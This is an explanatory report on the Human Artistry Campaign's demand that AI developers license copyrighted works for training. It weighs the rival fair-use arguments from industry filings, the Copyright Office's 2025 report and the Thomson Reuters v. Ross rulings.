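# The Human Artistry Campaign on AI training data, fair use and licensing

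## What the campaign is and what it demands

The Human Artistry Campaign demands that AI developers get permission from copyright owners, and pay them, before using their works to train a model. It is a coalition of unions, trade associations and rights organisations that began in the United States in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its members represent recording artists, record labels, songwriters, authors, actors, photographers, journalists and professional athletes. AI developers reply that the US doctrine of fair use already lets them train on such works without asking.

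### Training, copyright and fair use

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music or video. Each system uses a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters that determine what output follows from a given input. Training sets these numbers. To train a text model, a developer gathers documents, often by downloading them from the web in bulk, then removes duplicates and junk and converts the words into numerical codes. A program feeds the model one passage after another, has it predict the next word, measures the error and adjusts the parameters to make the next prediction slightly better. After many rounds, the model can write passages of its own. Image and music models train on different tasks, but they also learn by adjusting parameters over many examples.

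Developers copy a work when they download it, when they store a cleaned-up version, and when their program loads that version into memory. The finished model is not a library of files, although models sometimes reproduce parts of their training material. The campaign's demand concerns the copying done to train a model, so it would apply even to a model that never reproduced any of that material.

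Copyright gives the author of an original work, or whoever has acquired the author's rights, exclusive control over copying, adapting, distributing and publicly performing or displaying it. It protects the work's particular expression, but anyone may use its facts, ideas and general style. A licence is the owner's permission to do something copyright restricts, usually for money and within limits. One work can have several owners. A recorded song normally carries two copyrights, one in the composition, which songwriters and music publishers hold, and one in the recording, which a label often owns.

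US law also permits some copying with no licence at all. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act a court decides case by case whether a use is fair, weighing four factors:

- The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether it is commercial, and whether it adds a new purpose or character to the original, in which case lawyers call it transformative.
- The nature of the original. Copying a factual work is easier to defend than copying a novel or a song.
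- The amount copied, relative to the whole work. Training usually takes all of it.
- The effect on the market for the original, including the owner's chance to sell licences.

There is no formula for adding these up. Someone whose use is fair owes the copyright owner nothing and need not tell the owner about it, so under US law the campaign's demand for licences has force only where the fair-use defence fails.

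### Who belongs to it

The coalition launched on 16 March 2023 at SXSW, the music, film and technology festival in Austin, Texas, with a panel of two songwriters and a University of Texas professor. The launch release from the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, was titled *HUMAN ARTISTRY CAMPAIGN LAUNCHES, ANNOUNCES AI PRINCIPLES* (2023). It put the membership at more than 40 and listed 45 names, roughly two thirds of them from the music business. Music groups also founded the coalition. *Human Artistry Campaign*, a topic page on the trade news site Music Business Worldwide, credits the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA). On launch day, the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, named five founders: itself, the RIAA, the NMPA, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA and SoundExchange, which collects royalties for digital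 plays of recordings.

Most of the campaign's membership growth came within roughly its first six months. *How the Human Artistry Campaign is defending human creativity* (2023), from the British royalty society PRS for Music, gave a total of over 70 members in late June 2023. *Creators Now Have a Voice to Counter AI*, a column in TheWrap written during that summer's Hollywood strikes, gave 150 members in 33 countries. In May 2025 the campaign claimed more than 180 organisations in 34 countries. These totals need a little care, because by November 2024 the campaign's website was listing IFPI, the record industry's global body, and several of IFPI's national groups as separate members.

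The members differ in what they want from AI companies and in what they have to sell. Labels, music publishers, book publishers and news publishers own large stocks of copyrights and could license them in bulk. The Authors Guild and the photographers' associations represent individuals, many of whom own their work outright. Actors and session musicians often own no copyright in the films and recordings they appear on, so they receive a share of licence fees only if a contract or union agreement provides for it. They are mostly concerned with the use of their voices and faces. This is even more true of the players' unions of American football, baseball and ice hockey, all three of which joined at the launch. The campaign's principles cover both kinds of interest in a single demand, which applies to copyrighted works and to "voices and likenesses".

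The big film studios and streaming services refused to sign the principles, according to TheWrap, whose columnist guessed that they objected to a line about ensuring that human creators get paid. They too own enormous catalogues, but in 2023 writers and actors were also striking against them, partly over AI. The same column reported that the music-making platform BandLab had joined as the campaign's first member from the technology side.

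### The seven principles

Everyone who joins the campaign endorses seven principles. The first is that AI is a creative tool, like the synthesiser and the drum machine, with welcome uses in areas such as recommendations and royalty payments. "We embrace these technological advances," the coalition wrote. The second is that works made by humans will remain essential. The fifth is that copyright should protect human creativity and not output that machines generate alone. The seventh is a request to take part when governments make AI policy. The other three set out the campaign's position on AI training.

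The third principle is the central one. At launch, the campaign used its heading to call for "authorization, licensing, and compliance with all relevant state and federal laws". By June 2023 it had changed the heading to "authorization and free-market licensing from all rightsholders", which suits a coalition with members outside the United States and makes plain that a work with several owners needs consent from all of them. Under the unchanged text below the heading, copyright owners' permission is required, as it was for earlier technologies; creators and owners must keep exclusive control over how others use their content; and developers must ensure that an owner has approved and licensed whatever they train on.

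The campaign demands free-market licensing, in which the owner, or a body the owner has authorised, voluntarily grants a licence at a negotiated price. That rules out a compulsory licence, under which the law grants permission on fixed terms. In the United States, for example, anyone may record a cover of a song already released if they pay a royalty set by law. Free-market licensing also rules out an opt-out, under which developers may use a work until its owner objects. TheWrap reported that the campaign wanted an opt-in instead.

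The third principle requires developers to have licences for the content they train on, "including content previously used by any pre-trained AIs they may adopt". The quoted clause matters because few companies train a model from scratch. A small firm that wants a songwriting assistant will more likely take a general model from a larger company and train it further on a modest collection of songs. If the duty covered only its own training, the firm could license those songs and call the product fully licensed, even if the general model had been built from unlicensed work. The clause prevents this, but it also makes the firm answerable for copying that it did not do and may have no means of checking.

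The third principle also states that "the use of copyrighted works requires permission from the copyright owner", which treats as settled a question the courts are being asked to decide. US law has never required permission for every use; a reviewer, for example, may quote a novel without asking. The phrase "fair use" does not appear in the seven principles. They are best read as a statement of what the members want the rule to be, together with a claim that existing law mostly supports their position.

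The fourth principle is that governments should not create new exemptions that let developers use works without permission or payment. It is aimed at legislation such as the European Union's 2019 exception for text and data mining, which allows copying of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has reserved the rights. The launch version covered exemptions from copyright and other intellectual property laws. The version in Allegro's *Human Artistry Campaign celebrates creativity* (2025), which a New York musicians' union reprinted from the campaign's website, adds the right of publicity, a person's right to control commercial use of their name, face or voice. The principle covers only new exemptions, so it does not address the developers' main argument, which is that courts should apply an existing one, fair use.

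In March 2026, the White House set out what it wanted from federal AI legislation. According to the Recording Academy's *White House Proposes New National Framework for AI*, the administration repeated its view that training is fair use, but wanted the courts to decide and discouraged Congress from acting in ways that would affect their decision. The Academy, a founding member of the campaign, counted this as a concession to creators. It is one in that the administration proposed no exemption, but the administration also discouraged Congress from writing the campaign's licensing rule into law.

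The sixth principle asks for "complete recordkeeping" of the works, performances and likenesses that go into an AI system, and of how the developer used them. It also asks for content generated solely by AI to carry a label describing its inputs. Much of the third principle depends on this one, because an owner who cannot find out whether a developer copied a work cannot sell a licence for it or sue. The small firm with the borrowed model also cannot meet its duty unless the larger company kept records.

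The TRAIN Act, a bill that four senators from both parties reintroduced in July 2025, would put part of the sixth principle into practice by letting copyright holders subpoena a developer's training records to learn whether their work was in them. According to *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (Office of Senator Peter Welch, 2025), few AI companies disclose how they train their models. The campaign endorsed the bill, although it requires less than the principle does, because copyright holders would have to request the records and developers would not have to disclose anything to the public.

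The technology industry has objected to the bill since it was first introduced. In Chamber of Progress' *TRAIN Act Could Derail AI Innovation* (2024), the trade group's copyright policy director, Adam Eisgrau, opposed new rules for "what may prove perfectly legal conduct" while dozens of courts were still considering fair use. That is a reasonable argument against making developers pay before the courts have ruled, but a weaker one against making them disclose what they copied. A court considers fair use only after an owner brings a claim, and an owner who doesn't know what a developer copied will struggle to bring one.

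### The letter to the Senate

The Human Artistry Campaign applied its fourth and sixth principles in the spring of 2025. On 22 May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The next day, the campaign sent the Senate's two party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, a letter titled *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025).

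On training, the letter's signatories argued that sweeping away state laws that require developers to disclose their training data would make it "difficult or impossible to prove this theft has occurred". They named no such law, though California had passed one in 2024. They added that the Copyright Office had just reaffirmed that many forms of this conduct are illegal. This was the campaign's interpretation of the Office's 2025 report, released two weeks earlier, in which the Office said the answer depends on the facts of each use.

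The link to the fourth principle is weaker than the link to the sixth. Copyright is federal law, so a ban on state AI rules would not have exempted anyone from it. But the ban threatened the disclosure that owners need to enforce their copyrights, so its practical effect on them might have been similar to an exemption.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the provision, through an amendment from Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Maria Cantwell. In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*, the campaign thanked both senators and said the ban would have blocked laws giving "greater transparency about whose art was copied". There is little reason to credit the letter with the result. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17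 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, most of whom had concerns other than training data.

Efforts to override state AI laws continued. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some of them. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 29 November 2026) reported that none of the past year's main attempts was a statute. The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The bill does not list training data disclosure among these areas, and one of its two sponsors now wants stronger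 state laws to stand.

### Who speaks for the campaign

The campaign has no chief executive and works by consensus among its members. Its public voice since the summer of 2023 has been Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist and folklorist whom it hired as "explainer-in-chief". By July 2025 she was endorsing the TRAIN Act as the campaign's senior advisor. Her speakers' bureau, WWSG, called her the coalition's lead spokesperson and lobbyist in a 2026 notice, *Moiya McTier AI regulation isn't dead in D.C. but it's close*. The campaign also acts through petitions and open letters, including a January 2026 declaration, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", that drew hundreds of signatories, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

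Consensus within the campaign does not require every member to sign every statement. Of its claimed membership of more than 180, 33 signed the May 2025 letter, including SAG-AFTRA, the Recording Academy and the American Federation of Musicians, but not the RIAA or the NMPA. The RIAA plainly did not oppose the letter's aim, since its chairman, Mitch Glazier, publicly applauded the Senate vote. Still, a statement from the campaign shows only that some members signed it and that the rest, presumably, did not object.

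On 30 August 2023 the US Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights and advises Congress on them, asked for public comments on AI and copyright. The campaign appears to have filed nothing in its own name, but its members filed separately, and some of them cited the campaign's seven principles. Those principles fill a page or two and contain no case law, so the detailed arguments that training needs permission come from the members' filings. Each filing commits only the organisation that signed it.

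## Why the campaign's members say training needs permission, and how AI developers answer

The U.S. Copyright Office opened its 2023 inquiry with a notice, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). The Office asked what developers train on, where they get it, what copies they make and how long those copies last. It also asked when training without permission would be fair use, how to measure the effect on a work's market, and whether owners should have to opt in or opt out. The Office received more than 10,000 comments, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

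OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI all told the Office that training is fair use, as Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023) reported. Two filings from the music business make the opposing case in detail. One is A2IM and RIAA's *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music and Recording Industry Association*, in which the trade group for independent labels joined the RIAA and both listed the campaign's seven principles as signatories. The other comes from the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), one of the campaign's founders. Neither filing numbers its argument, but both rest on four premises:

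1. Training reproduces protected works.
2. Copying works in order to generate competing ones is not a sufficiently different purpose.
3. The copying harms the market for the works.
4. Neither the scale of the copying nor its benefit to the public excuses it.

If all four claims hold, the fair-use defence fails and the developer needs a licence. Both filings accept that courts decide fair use case by case, so the claims are about how courts should decide most cases. A2IM and RIAA write that training a model whose output competes with the works it was trained on comes close to being "presumptively not fair use".

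### One song, from download to imitation

Suppose a company building a music generator wants to train it on a particular recorded song. Months later, a customer asks the generator for something in the same style and gets a new track with a different tune and lyrics.

| Step | Is there a copy? | What the sides dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The company downloads the song | Yes, of the recording and the composition | Whether fair use covers it |
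| Staff clean, label and store the file | Yes, usually several | Whether fair use covers them |
| A program loads the song and adjusts the model | Yes, in memory, perhaps briefly | Whether the copy lasts long enough to count, and whether its purpose is new |
| The company keeps the finished model | Disputed | Whether the parameters contain the song or only patterns |
| The model generates the new track | Not of the tune or words | Whether the track reuses the recorded sounds, and whether its competition counts as harm |

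How the company got the song can lead to further legal claims. A2IM and RIAA argue that ripping it from a streaming service breaks a separate law against bypassing digital locks, and that removing the ownership information breaks another. Fair use would not necessarily be a defense to either claim.

### Whether training copies the song

The two sides mostly agree about the facts of the early steps. Davis's article for The Verge, *AI companies have all kinds of arguments against paying for copyrighted content*, quoted Google's admission that "as a technological matter, copies need to be made". OpenAI had conceded the same to the US patent office in its *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection*, and the NMPA quoted that concession against it.

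A copy counts in law only if it lasts for more than a "transitory duration", which could give developers a defence. A2IM and RIAA reply that developers train, test, adjust and train again, so they keep the dataset throughout. A song might spend only a fraction of a second in a chip's memory, but the file stays on a disk. The NMPA adds that deleting the file afterwards makes no difference, and that whoever assembles a dataset infringes even if nobody trains on it. That matters because the collector and the trainer are often different organisations. A2IM and RIAA call it "data laundering" when a company trains a commercial product on a dataset that someone else compiled for research, and they want both held liable.

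Whether the finished model is itself a copy is harder to settle. US law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated". The NMPA argues that a model fits this definition because it can produce near-verbatim lyrics. Music publishers alleged in a lawsuit that October that Anthropic's model Claude could do so. Anthropic (2023) answered that a model consists of parameters, which it called "unprotectable facts". It granted that a model can memorise portions of its training data in limited circumstances, and said it removes duplicates and filters outputs to prevent this.

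The members' evidence shows that a model can contain the songs it is able to reproduce, but not that it contains every song it trained on. The NMPA itself describes what remains after training as "algorithmic representations of how works of a given type are constructed", which is close to what developers mean by a pattern. A2IM and RIAA wrote that memorisation "surely extends" to music models, but they gave no example of a music model repeating a recording. Their argument does not depend on this point, though, because the file saved to disk for training is already a copy.

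The developers' main defense is the purpose of the copying. According to The Decoder's *Meta, Google, OpenAI defend AI's transformative use of copyrighted data*, Meta argued that training is not a "consumptive" use, and that it is fair use even if copyright does apply. OpenAI wrote that copyright does not protect the information its models learn, in a passage quoted by Locus' *AI News* (2023). Meta added that taking facts and ideas from a work does not infringe copyright, whether a person does it by "learning from a book" or a machine does it. Google also compared training to reading.

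A songwriter who hears a song on the radio and picks up its chord changes has made no copy, and copyright gives the owner no control over listening. If she saved an unlicensed copy to study at home, she too would need permission or a defence. So the comparison with human learning does not remove an AI company's need for permission or a defence when it copies songs for training. It does support the narrower point that much of what the company wants from those songs, such as chord patterns and the conventions of a genre, is free for anyone to use.

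The members deny that developers take only general patterns from the works they train on. A2IM and RIAA dispute that computers learn or infer anything. The NMPA makes a better argument, based on how the models are trained. Some music and image models are trained to compress a work and then rebuild it, or to recover a work after it has been obscured with random noise. The closer the result is to the original, the better the model has done. The NMPA calls this "straightforward copying". That goes too far, since the training is meant to make the model do well on works outside its training data. But the method does show that the model derives its general patterns from each song's particular expression.

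### Whether the purpose is new

Developers rely on older rulings to argue that a company may copy whole works to get at something unprotected. The best known is *Authors Guild v. Google*, the Google Books case. Google scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search their full text, but showed them only short snippets around the search term. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that this was fair use, even though Google had copied entire books, because users got information about the books and could not read them there instead of buying them.

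Anthropic cited rulings on intermediate copying, where the copy is a step towards a product that does not contain it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade copied Sega's code to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court held that the copying was fair, although the new games competed with Sega's. Anthropic argued that training works the same way, because the developer copies text to measure statistical relationships between words and the model then writes something new. Adobe also relied on *Sega*, pointing out that the public got more games.

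The NMPA also cites *Sega*, for its holding that intermediate copying can infringe even if the final product contains nothing copied. Both citations are accurate, because the court held that such copying can infringe and then found that in this case it was fair use. On Google Books, the NMPA, A2IM and RIAA reply that Google made no new books and directed readers to existing ones, while a music generator makes new music. They add that the Supreme Court's 2021 ruling for Google against Oracle, which cited *Sega* with approval, concerned functional computer code, whereas a song is wholly creative expression.

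They put more weight on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2023, months before the filings. Lynn Goldsmith had photographed the musician Prince, and Andy Warhol made silkscreen portraits from her photograph. After Warhol died, his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. The Court held that the first fair-use factor favoured Goldsmith because her photograph and the licensed image served much the same purpose, illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and the licence was commercial. Warhol's new style and meaning did not outweigh that.

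The NMPA concludes from this that a commercial use with the same purpose as the original will probably lose on the first factor. It argues that people listen to both the original song and the generated track for enjoyment, and that the company copied the song so it could sell the track. A2IM and RIAA go further, writing that the key inquiry is now whether the AI tool's purpose is to generate content that competes with the works it was trained on. The Court did not say that. It was comparing the use of one image with the use of another, and the case involved no AI tool.

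Anthropic argues that the same decision, *Warhol*, supports fair use because the Court was concerned with uses that replace the original, and measuring how words relate to one another does not replace any work. In a reply filing, the Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents copyright owners, accepted that courts before *Warhol* often ruled a use fair once they had found it transformative, but argued that this outcome was far less certain after *Warhol*.

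Much of this disagreement is about which use to examine. *Google Books* is the closer precedent if the use is the copying during training, since the purpose of that copying is analysis, while *Warhol* is closer if the use is the whole business of turning recordings into a machine that makes music. The filings don't settle the choice, but what a product does can make one description more natural. OpenAI, in the submission the NMPA quotes, described its MuseNet system as making music files "meant to sound like a specific genre or artist", and it is hard to call that purpose unrelated to the music it trained on. Claude, by contrast, also summarises documents and writes software, so a novelist whose book helped train it faces competition from only some of what it does. The members' argument about purpose is therefore much more convincing for a music generator than for a general assistant.

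### What the song's owners lose

The Office asked whether market harm should mean competition with the particular work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. A2IM and RIAA want courts to count every potential market for the work and to consider what would happen if many companies trained the same way. They say that generated tracks draw listeners away from recordings, that rights holders lose fees developers would otherwise pay for training, and that machine-made audio floods streaming services. As evidence of the flood, they cite Boomy, a music generator whose users had made 14.4 million tracks by May 2023, which the company boasted was almost 14% of the world's recorded music.

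A2IM and RIAA also write that purely machine-made music "has little appeal to genuine fans", which seems to conflict with their claim that AI tools generate plain substitutes. The two claims are partly compatible, because streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to plays, so even background noise takes a share. But part of the problem the groups describe is fraud, in which people use bots to play AI tracks and collect the royalties. This would be just as harmful if the generator had trained only on licensed songs.

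Anthropic answered that the legal question is whether a use substitutes for the original, and that making a market more competitive does not count as substitution. It accepted that AI might cause short-term economic disruption, but thought this was unlikely to be a copyright issue.

Our generated track shows why the choice of measure matters. If a film-maker uses it and would otherwise have licensed the song, the owners have lost a fee. They would have lost the same fee to a human band playing in the same style, but would have had no claim. US law is especially clear about recordings, because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act lets anyone make a new recording that imitates an old one as exactly as they can, though they may still need a licence for the composition. A2IM and RIAA respond that the generated track is not an independent performance, because the system has processed the original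 sounds and is "essentially remixing" them. This argument would be strong if the track contained recognisable pieces of the recording. If the track shares only a style, the argument depends on the unproven claim that the model stores every recording it trained on.

The members can also connect the competition to the copying by arguing that the track could not have been made so cheaply, or perhaps at all, without the unlicensed copies. This argument requires a court to count harm from output that does not itself infringe, and the members disagree about whether output should count. A2IM and RIAA say it should. The NMPA wrote in a footnote that output should not be part of the analysis of training copies, though it also complained about competing works elsewhere in the filing.

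The argument from lost training fees avoids this difficulty but risks being circular. Anyone who relies on fair use has avoided a fee, so if that fee always counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the copyright owner. Courts have avoided this by counting only fees lost in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The NMPA argues that the market for training licences now passes this test, and points to deals such as OpenAI's with the Associated Press.

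Such deals may be for something other than permission to train. In its *Summary of Ex Parte Meeting Regarding Copyright Office Artificial Intelligence Study* (2024), OpenAI wrote that it does not enter partnerships solely for publicly available data, but pays for private archives and for uses that "would exceed fair use", such as showing users long excerpts. If so, a deal with a publisher is weak evidence of a market for the right to train on publicly available material. OpenAI had an obvious interest in describing its deals this way, so the purpose of each one would need to be checked against its terms.

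### Scale and public benefit

Developers also argued that a duty to license would make AI development unworkable. In comments Davis collected, Microsoft said it was infeasible to get consent at the necessary scale, and Meta predicted chaos as developers tried to identify millions of copyright owners. Meta added that any fair royalty would be tiny because no single work matters much to the model. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said investors had put billions of dollars into AI on the understanding that copying works for training was legal.

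A2IM and RIAA reply that it would be backwards for copyright law to excuse massive infringement while punishing modest infringement, because more copying harms more markets. The NMPA contrasts training with Google Books, whose search engine would have given wrong answers if it had scanned only half of each book. Training has no such threshold, it argues, because more data improves a model gradually. A developer could therefore use licensed works and accept a somewhat weaker model. Both filings cite models that their developers said were trained on licensed material, though these examples don't show how widely that approach could work.

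The members are right that copying on a large scale doesn't make it lawful. But scale can matter to fair use, because a model trained on ten million songs is less likely to depend on any one of them. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said training on large numbers of works was "generally" fair use, and added that it had chosen that word deliberately because some facts would make the question harder. A song might be one of ten million used to train a general model, or one of forty used to tune a model to imitate a single singer. A2IM and RIAA see no legal difference between the two cases, only that copying is easier to prove in the tuned model. The developers' argument that models learn general patterns fits the general model far better.

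Meta's point about tiny royalties also creates a problem for developers. If a single song contributes almost nothing, the company loses almost nothing by leaving it out when the owner objects. Developers can reply that they would lose a great deal by leaving out all such songs. That is true, but it means the songs are worth something together, and the question is who should get that value.

Public benefit carries weight in fair use, as *Google Books* and *Sega* both show, so the members go too far if they mean it never counts. The NMPA makes a narrower and sounder point when it quotes the Court in *Warhol* rejecting the idea that any innovative use is automatically transformative. It also asks the Office to err on the side of creators where the law is uncertain, arguing that lost livelihoods may be permanent while slower AI development is not. This policy argument gives Congress a reason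 to act, but a court applying the four factors does not have to resolve doubts in favour of one side.

### Consent and infringement

The campaign appeals to the public mostly on moral grounds, arguing that people should decide whether a machine trains on what they make. One can accept that and still think training is lawful, because fair use can permit copying without the owner's consent, even where the owner would refuse if asked. A2IM and RIAA tell the Office that copyright is an "opt-in" system and that every reproduction requires consent, then add that fair use is an exception. Because of that exception, a lack of consent does not by itself make training unlawful, but the developer must prove its fair use defence.

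The moral and legal claims also belong to different people. If our singer assigned her rights to a label, the label can license the recording for training against her wishes. A2IM and RIAA acknowledge that a creator who does not own the copyright generally cannot sue for infringement, though some who are still owed royalties may be able to. If the generated track imitates the singer's voice, her best claim is probably under laws on publicity and false endorsement, and it does not depend on whether the company copied her recording. If the track imitates only her style, she may feel robbed but has no copyright claim.

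A2IM and RIAA suggest that Congress may one day need to create a new exclusive right over the "ingestion" of works by AI models, depending on how the technology changes. Google wrote that if developers could train without making copies, there would be no copyright question. Both statements imply that the present legal claim depends on the copying involved in training. The moral claim does not depend on copying, because a songwriter who objects to a machine learning from her work would object just as much if it could do so without making a copy.

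Not all creators make the moral claim. The Authors Alliance (2023), a group of authors who favour wide access to their work, sent the Copyright Office accounts from authors who use generative AI in their work. Creative Commons, whose free licences many artists and writers use to share their work, consulted its community during 2023 and concluded that training is generally fair use, but warned that AI could do significant harm. It summarises its response in *CC Responds to the United States Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry*. Public Knowledge (2023), a Washington consumer group that has long argued for broad fair use, also filed comments. Neither these groups nor the campaign can speak for every creator. Some of the groups' supporters want others to reuse their work, while a record label's business depends on charging for reuse. A rule requiring permission would therefore suit the label better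 than an author who would have agreed anyway.

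## How the Copyright Office and the courts have judged the fair-use defence

The Copyright Office responded to the 2023 comments on 9 May 2025, when it released a "pre-publication" version of its report on AI training. The Office expects some training on copyrighted works to be fair use and some not to be. It wrote the report "without opining on specific cases", and judges may follow its reasoning but do not have to.

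The report's standing within the government is also a little uncertain. The Office promised a final version "in the near future", with no substantive changes. Within days of the release, the Trump administration had fired the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, and the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter. HHR Art Law (2025) wrote that it remained to be seen how far the report would become the Office's policy. In August 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office still offered only the pre-publication version on its *Artificial Intelligence Study* page and promised a final one "in the future".

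### How the Office applied the four factors

On the first factor, the purpose of the copying, the U.S. Copyright Office sided partly with developers. It wrote that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied dataset "will often be transformative". For example, people read Raymond Chandler's novel *The Big Sleep* for pleasure, but a language model trained on copies of it in several languages might translate emails or correct grammar. The Office added that transformativeness is a matter of degree and depends on what the developer builds.

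| What the developer uses the model for | How transformative, in the Office's view |
|---|---|
| Research, or a closed task such as moderating online posts | Most transformative |
| A wide range of tasks, after training on a large and varied dataset | Often transformative |
| Generating new sound recordings, after training on existing ones | Modestly at best |
| Finding news articles and summarising them for a user | Less likely to be transformative |
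| Drawing an animated series' characters, after further training on its images | Hard to see as transformative |

The developer of the same audio model would have a stronger fair-use defence if it used the model to remove distortion from recordings. Training also looks more transformative if filters reliably stop the model from reproducing works, or from writing fiction and songs at all.

The Office rejected two common arguments from developers. Some had called training "non-expressive" because it extracts only statistics. The Office replied that language models absorb how authors select and arrange words across whole documents, which it called "the essence of linguistic expression". Others had compared training to human learning. The Office answered that a student cannot copy every book in the library and claim fair use, and that no student remembers books perfectly or writes at a machine's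 speed. The point about copying is sound, but it is weaker against a company that buys its books, as the student would have to.

The second factor disfavours fair use when the works are creative. The Office wrote that copying whole works normally counts against a developer under the third factor, but may be reasonable if the purpose is transformative, the model needs that much data and little of the copied material reaches users. It also said that knowingly training on pirated works should count against fair use but not decide the matter by itself. The Office found strong claims of public benefit on both sides and did not think they changed the balance.

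The Copyright Office said that noncommercial research that cannot reproduce the works is likely to be fair use, but that copying expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted competing content is unlikely to be fair when licences are reasonably available. Its report concluded, a little more broadly, that commercial use of vast troves of copyrighted works to make competing expression, especially after illegal access, goes beyond the established limits of fair use. Most commercial training falls between the two extremes, and the Office left those cases to the courts.

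### Lost sales, dilution and lost fees

The report helped the campaign's members most on the fourth factor, the effect on the market, where the Office counted three kinds of harm.

Lost sales are the most familiar kind of market harm. If a chatbot will reproduce a novel on request, some people won't buy it. A company that builds its training library from pirated books has also avoided buying them. Some firms make datasets specifically to sell for training, and they lose their intended customers when developers copy the data without paying.

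Market dilution is more contentious because the output need not copy any earlier work. In the Office's example, thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, and readers buy fewer of the human-written romances that the model trained on. The Office applied the same reasoning to imitations of an author's style and to royalty pools. If a streaming service divides $1 million among 100 million plays, each play earns one cent. If generated tracks add 25 million plays and the pool stays the same, the rate falls to 0.8 cents, and a musician who still gets a million plays earns $8,000 instead of $10,000.

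Meta, citing *Sega*, had told the Office that this kind of harm does not count against fair use. Authors Alliance said it could think of no fair-use case that had measured harm so broadly. The Office conceded that it was in "uncharted territory", but pointed out that the statute covers any "effect" on the potential market and that AI systems produce work at a speed and scale that earlier copiers could not.

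The wording of the statute doesn't settle this. It covers any effect on the market for "the copyrighted work", in the singular. Under that wording, a novelist who can show that her own sales fell has a much stronger argument than one who complains of harm to the romance genre. Causation seems the harder problem. A developer could flood the same market using a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright romances. Unlicensed copying would then be responsible only for the harm beyond what that model would have caused, which might be small. An author's best reply is that recent, popular books make the output good enough to sell, but she would need evidence for that.

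Counting lost licensing fees as harm again raises the problem of circularity. Katherine Lee and her co-authors put it to the Office in another form, arguing that a licensing market counts against fair use, but no such market can develop if the copying is fair. In reply, the Office relied on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which a federal appeals court in New York ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost fees because a workable system for licensing such copies existed. The Office wrote that, under this approach, available licences weigh against unlicensed training, but where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable, there is no market to harm and the factor may favour the developer.

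This reduces the circularity but does not quite remove it. Whether a market is likely to develop depends partly on whether developers expect courts to make them pay, and a company may sign a deal mainly to avoid being sued. Such deals show that owners can sell licences, but they are weaker evidence that the law would require developers to pay.

### The report beside the campaign's third principle

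The Copyright Office accepted much of the campaign members' reasoning for the third principle's rule that all training needs permission. It agreed that training uses expression as well as facts, that AI-generated recordings serve much the same purpose as the old ones, and that a large volume of non-infringing output can count as harm.

The Copyright Office did not accept the campaign's third principle, which makes no exceptions. Under the Office's report, a university training a model for research might not need a licence, and neither might a company with effective filters and training data that nobody is in a position to license. The report also favours some of the campaign's constituents over others. The campaign demands authorisation from "all rightsholders", but a major label with a catalogue and a licensing department can show a market that unlicensed training harms much more easily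 than someone who posts poems online.

The campaign appears to have published no detailed response to the report. In its Senate letter, it interpreted the report to mean that many forms of unlicensed training are illegal. The report's conclusion gives this interpretation some support, but the Office also wrote that it could not "prejudge litigation outcomes". The campaign therefore presented a prediction about how courts would rule as if it were a finding.

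### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The clearest court victory for the campaign's members came in a case about legal research, which involved neither art nor generative AI. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, hired a contractor to help it build a rival search engine. The contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and several passages from court decisions, graded by how well they answered it. It used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and Ross trained its program on the memos.

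In 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas declined to decide fair use before trial, but in February 2025 he ruled that Ross had infringed 2,243 Thomson Reuters headnotes and that its use was not fair. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, Thomson Reuters won the first and fourth fair-use factors, and Ross won the second and third, which were less important. One of Bibas's reasons was harm to a potential market for AI training data, which is the argument from lost fees.

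The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. This was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She wrote that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that Ross had used them for a highly similar purpose, aiming to compete directly with their owner. Ross had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

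This strongly supports the members' second premise, that copying works to build a competitor is not a sufficiently different purpose. Ross lost even though its search engine produced no new text and showed users only passages from court decisions, which anyone may copy. A music generator seems to have a weaker defence, because its output competes with the songs it trained on. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) drew a similar lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

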